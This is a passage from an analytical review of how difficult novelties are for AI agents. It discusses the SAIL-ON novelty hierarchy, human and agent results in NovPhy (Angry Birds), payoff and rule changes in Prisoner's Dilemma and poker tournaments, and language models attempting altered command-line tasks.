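They also divide complexity into intrinsic and extrinsic. Intrinsic complexity exists regardless of the agent. It covers the environment (its objects, agents, relations and rules) and the task's solution space, which is the number and variety of ways to complete the task. Extrinsic complexity depends on the agent and covers its goals, its possible plans, how its performance is scored, and its skills, including its hardware. For example, a big rock in the path is significant for a robot vacuum cleaner but not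 for a robot bulldozer.

The environment alone predicts little about how hard a novelty will be. Suppose the number of paths in a maze rises from two to ten. If only one leads to the goal, an agent that chooses at random now succeeds one time in ten instead of one time in two. If all ten lead there, the maze is no harder than before. Adding a boulder makes the environment more complex, because it introduces a new class of object, but can make the task easier by blocking wrong turns. In SAIL-ON's terms, the boulder is an object novelty whichever square it occupies, but its position could determine whether it helps or hinders the agent.

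Doctor and colleagues also give an agent-based measure, taken from earlier work by Pereyda and Holder, which is based on the simplest agent of a given kind that can reach a given score. They trained neural networks on CartPole at one value of gravity, tested them at another, and recorded the fewest layers needed to keep the pole up for 100 and for 200 seconds. Higher scores took more layers, more so when gravity had increased than when it had decreased. Higher gravity therefore makes CartPole harder for these networks, but it made almost no difference to the agent that simulates each push, so a single figure for its difficulty would be wrong for one of them.

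Doctor and colleagues propose estimating complexity from the number of possible states and actions, how rare the successful paths are, and how varied the important information is. They recommend combining these into a single value but give no formula for doing so. As some evidence that complexity is related to performance, they cite a study of language data in which measures such as word rarity correlated strongly with a standard classifier's performance. They leave open whether tasks in a more complex domain are always harder, or harder only on average. The maze example shows that such tasks are not always harder, at least if adding a boulder counts as adding complexity.

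### Does difficulty rise with the level?

The SAIL-ON hierarchy would be the easiest predictor to use, since anyone can look up a novelty's level without building a graph or training a network. Readers could infer from DARPA's draft that later levels are harder. Langley made the narrower prediction that agents would have less trouble with changed structures than with changed processes. The working group later stated that difficulty does not necessarily rise with the level.

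*NovPhy*, the Angry Birds test environment, has results for all eight levels. Gamage and colleagues tested 47 people, aged 20 to 35 and with little or no experience of the game, and 11 computer agents. People had four tasks with each novelty they met, and agents had 40. The table gives figures for people and two of the agents. Datalab uses hand-written strategies and had to detect novelties itself. DQN Adapt is a reinforcement learner with an added component for adapting, and the evaluators told it when the novelty began. "Detected" is the percentage of trials with a correct detection and no false alarm. "Solved" is the percentage of tasks solved in the second half of the novel tasks.

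| Level | People: detected | People: solved | Datalab: detected | DQN Adapt: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | 100 | 95 | 65 | 79 |
| 2. Agents | 95 | 85 | 49 | 73 |
| 3. Actions | 90 | 78 | 44 | 56 |
| 4. Relations | 100 | 97 | 27 | 0 |
| 5. Interactions | 95 | 69 | 42 | 75 |
| 6. Environments | 96 | 92 | 44 | 1 |
| 7. Goals | 92 | 78 | 43 | 45 |
| 8. Events | 97 | 76 | 46 | 21 |

Success tends to fall as the level rises. The rank correlation is about −0.5 for people and −0.6 for DQN Adapt, but with only eight points, chance produces correlations of that size fairly often. Each level also had only one novelty. The object novelty, at level one, was a new colour, which hardly affects how to aim. A new object that exploded on contact might have made level one the hardest level.

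The relation novelty, which moves the slingshot to the right-hand side, is the easiest for people and the hardest for DQN Adapt. Gamage and colleagues attribute the agent's difficulty to the trajectory planner it uses to aim, which came with the test environment and works only under normal conditions. The planner fails when the slingshot is moved or gravity is reversed, and the agent cannot adjust it. Someone who knew about the planner could have predicted both failures without knowing the novelties' levels.

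Difficulty also depended on the situation. Averaged over all eight novelties, DQN Adapt solved 59 per cent of tasks that involved rolling an object but only 11 per cent of those that needed several forces.

Langley's prediction fits the human results better than the agent's. The new colour and the moved slingshot change only structures, and people solved 95 and 97 per cent of those tasks, respectively. The stronger updraught, magnetic wood, reversed gravity and reversed updraught change processes, and people solved between 69 and 92 per cent of those tasks. DQN Adapt solved 79 per cent of the tasks with the new colour, none with the moved slingshot, and 75 per cent with the magnetic wood.

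In the crafting game Polycraft, Goel and colleagues' basic agent detected relocated traders, a structural change, far more often than changes in how other characters behaved, as Langley would predict. But it succeeded at its task much less often when the traders had moved.

Even whether new classes or new attributes are harder to detect depends on the agent. Muhammad and colleagues' agent detected new classes of object much more easily than changed attributes, while the Monopoly agent with separate scores for the two detected attribute changes more easily. The working group was right to drop the claim that difficulty rises with the level of novelty.

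### Fixed strategies and altered payoffs

The hierarchy's categories are broad, so narrower ones might predict difficulty better. Kejriwal and colleagues changed only payoffs in one game and only rules in another. They used strategies that never learn, which removes differences in how well agents adapt.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. In the study's normal version, each player gets 6 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. Thirty strategies played one another in matches of 100 rounds, first with these payoffs and then with 20 altered sets. The impact of a novelty is the average absolute change in one strategy's score against another. A pair's scores always add up to 1.

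| Altered payoffs | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All multiplied by 100 | 600 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | None |
| Same order, different values | 60 | 0 | 1,000 | 6 | Minimal |
| Matching choices pay more | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | Moderate |
| Two payoffs swapped | 6 | 10 | 0 | 1 | High |

Neither the size nor the type of a change predicts how hard the novelty is. Multiplying every payoff by 100 has no effect, while swapping a 10 and a 0 causes one of the largest disruptions. Type doesn't separate hard novelties from easy ones because all 20 alter payoffs. Under SAIL-ON's formal test, all of them would probably count as goal novelties, since each replaces the formula that scores performance.

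A simple rule nevertheless sorts the novelties by impact. Two players who make the same choice earn the same, so one gets ahead only when their choices differ. The winner then depends on whether defecting alone earns more than cooperating alone. If it still does, the same player wins as before the novelty. If the two payoffs are equal, every match is a tie. If cooperating alone earns more, the winner and loser swap. All 14 novelties that Kejriwal and colleagues place in an impact group fit this rule. The three with minimal impact keep the normal order of the two payoffs, the four with moderate impact make them equal, and the seven with high impact reverse them.

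Kejriwal and colleagues call their study descriptive rather than predictive, and say they cannot forecast the effect of an unseen novelty without running the tournament. It seems that one could for these strategies and this way of scoring. They hope to predict impact from a novelty's mathematical or semantic distance from the original game, but a distance between payoffs would have to stay the same when payoffs change by a factor of 100 and increase when they are swapped. Anyone building such a measure would first have to work out what decides a match, and the distance would then add little.

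A novelty can have a high impact on a fixed strategy and still be easy to adapt to, because impact is measured without letting the agent adapt. After the swap, a learning agent would mainly have to exchange the roles of cooperation and defection, which is a small change.

The poker experiment tested ten strategies in pairs, with 1,000 hands for each pair, and measured how five rule changes affected each player's share of the cash. Making players exchange hands before the showdown had an impact of about 0.09, and allowing only "all-in" or "fold" after the first three shared cards had one of about 0.07. Shuffling the ranking of hands, so that a high card might beat a full house, had much less effect, although it sounds more drastic. A likely reason is that several strategies bet the same way whatever cards they hold.

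The player that acted at random had the highest "robustness" of the ten players. Kejriwal and colleagues attribute this to its lack of any pattern that a rule change could disrupt. But they define robustness as the average score with the novelty present and do not subtract the score without it. Under normal rules, the random player was already taking about three-quarters of the cash from one of the more sophisticated strategies, so its high score may show only that it was good at beating these particular opponents.

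### Language models in altered software

Singh and colleagues tested agents that can adapt. They ran seven language models, all available by the summer of 2026, on 345 pairs of command-line tasks, with five attempts at each task. Each pair has an original task and an altered version, which keeps the same instructions and success test but makes a known solution fail. A program checked that an adapted solution still works. The pairs come from three sets of tasks, and the table gives success rates averaged over the seven models.

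| Task set | Pairs | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Fall in points | Share of successes lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1 | 53.4 | 30.7 | 37 |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6 | 37.6 | 26.0 | 41 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2 | 39.8 | 16.5 | 29 |

Even the ranking of the task sets depends on the measure of loss. The drop in points is largest on Endless Terminals, but the share of original successes lost is largest on TB-Lite. A model that solves few of the original tasks can only drop a few points, so a small drop may reflect a weak model rather than an easy novelty.

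Performance on the original tasks did not reliably predict performance on the altered ones. On the Endless Terminals pairs, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks (94.5 per cent to 92.7) but lower when the novelties were present (61.9 to 74.7). A difficulty score calculated from one of these models would mislead anyone deploying the other.

The examples show that the type of change is a poor guide to difficulty. Two of the novelties alter how a tool behaves, but only one produces an error message. In that task, a changed command will not start a server in the background and immediately prints an error. In the other, log files use a different text encoding, so a search for "ERROR" finds nothing and reports no fault, which looks like a valid answer. GPT-5.4-mini suspected the result in one run, examined the raw bytes and counted the lines correctly. In another run, the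 stronger GPT-5.5 repeated its searches and reported zeros.

It seems possible to use one model's solutions to help predict where another will have trouble, since models that share habits probably share weak points. The pipeline derived its novelties from GPT-5.5's solutions, yet the other models encountered the altered component in more than 90 per cent of their attempts, and few successful attempts avoided it. This kind of prediction uses the agent's plan, which no list of novelty types includes.

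To get a balanced mix of easy and hard novelties, Singh and colleagues ran two other sets of trials, with GPT-5.4-mini and the weaker Ministral-14B, and sorted the pairs by how far success fell. This method is sensible, but it measures difficulty instead of predicting it from a description. The average falls in success also partly reflect which pairs the researchers selected.

Training also changed how difficult the novelties were. A small model, Qwen3-8B, solved 11.1 per cent of the altered Endless Terminals tasks after ordinary training on command-line work. It solved 29.5 per cent after training on the same amount of data, half of it altered versions of the same training tasks. Neither training set included the test tasks. Because the novelties in the test stayed the same, any fixed difficulty score for them would have been out of date by the end of training.

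### Separate measures for detection, characterisation and accommodation

A single difficulty score is part of the problem, because it combines three jobs that different features of a novelty make hard. In *NovPhy*, people were slower to detect changed actions, interactions and goals because they could not see these changes before taking a shot. Accommodating a novelty was harder when the task needed an accurate shot, as did many of those with changed interactions, goals and events. People could also adapt without noticing a change. When the updraught was stronger and a single hit was enough, their success did not depend on whether they had detected the change, probably because they only had to adjust their aim slightly.

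The command-line agents show the same separation, with diagnosis in between. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was unexpected in 80.6 and 80.0 per cent of their altered Endless Terminals runs, so a detection score alone would barely distinguish them. GPT-5.5 went on to identify the cause in 78.5 per cent and to revise its approach successfully in 77.5 per cent, compared with 55.3 and 47.1 per cent for Grok-4.20.

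Singh and colleagues also measured accommodation more directly, by telling the agent in its instructions what had changed but not how to respond. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost performance on average, and between 59 and 82 per cent for individual models. Some of the difficulty therefore remained when the agent knew about the change, but most of it lay in finding out what had changed, which RED leaves out.

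Evaluators could report three figures for each novelty and agent: how often the agent detects the change, how often it correctly identifies a change it has detected, and how often it succeeds when it is told what has changed. Multiplying them would not give the overall success rate, because agents sometimes succeed without a diagnosis. GPT-5.5 succeeded 68 per cent of the time when it revised its approach without first diagnosing the problem, compared with 96 per cent when it made a diagnosis first. Identifying the change, or characterisation, is the least studied of the three. *NovPhy* does not test it, and Gamage and colleagues list it among possible extensions.
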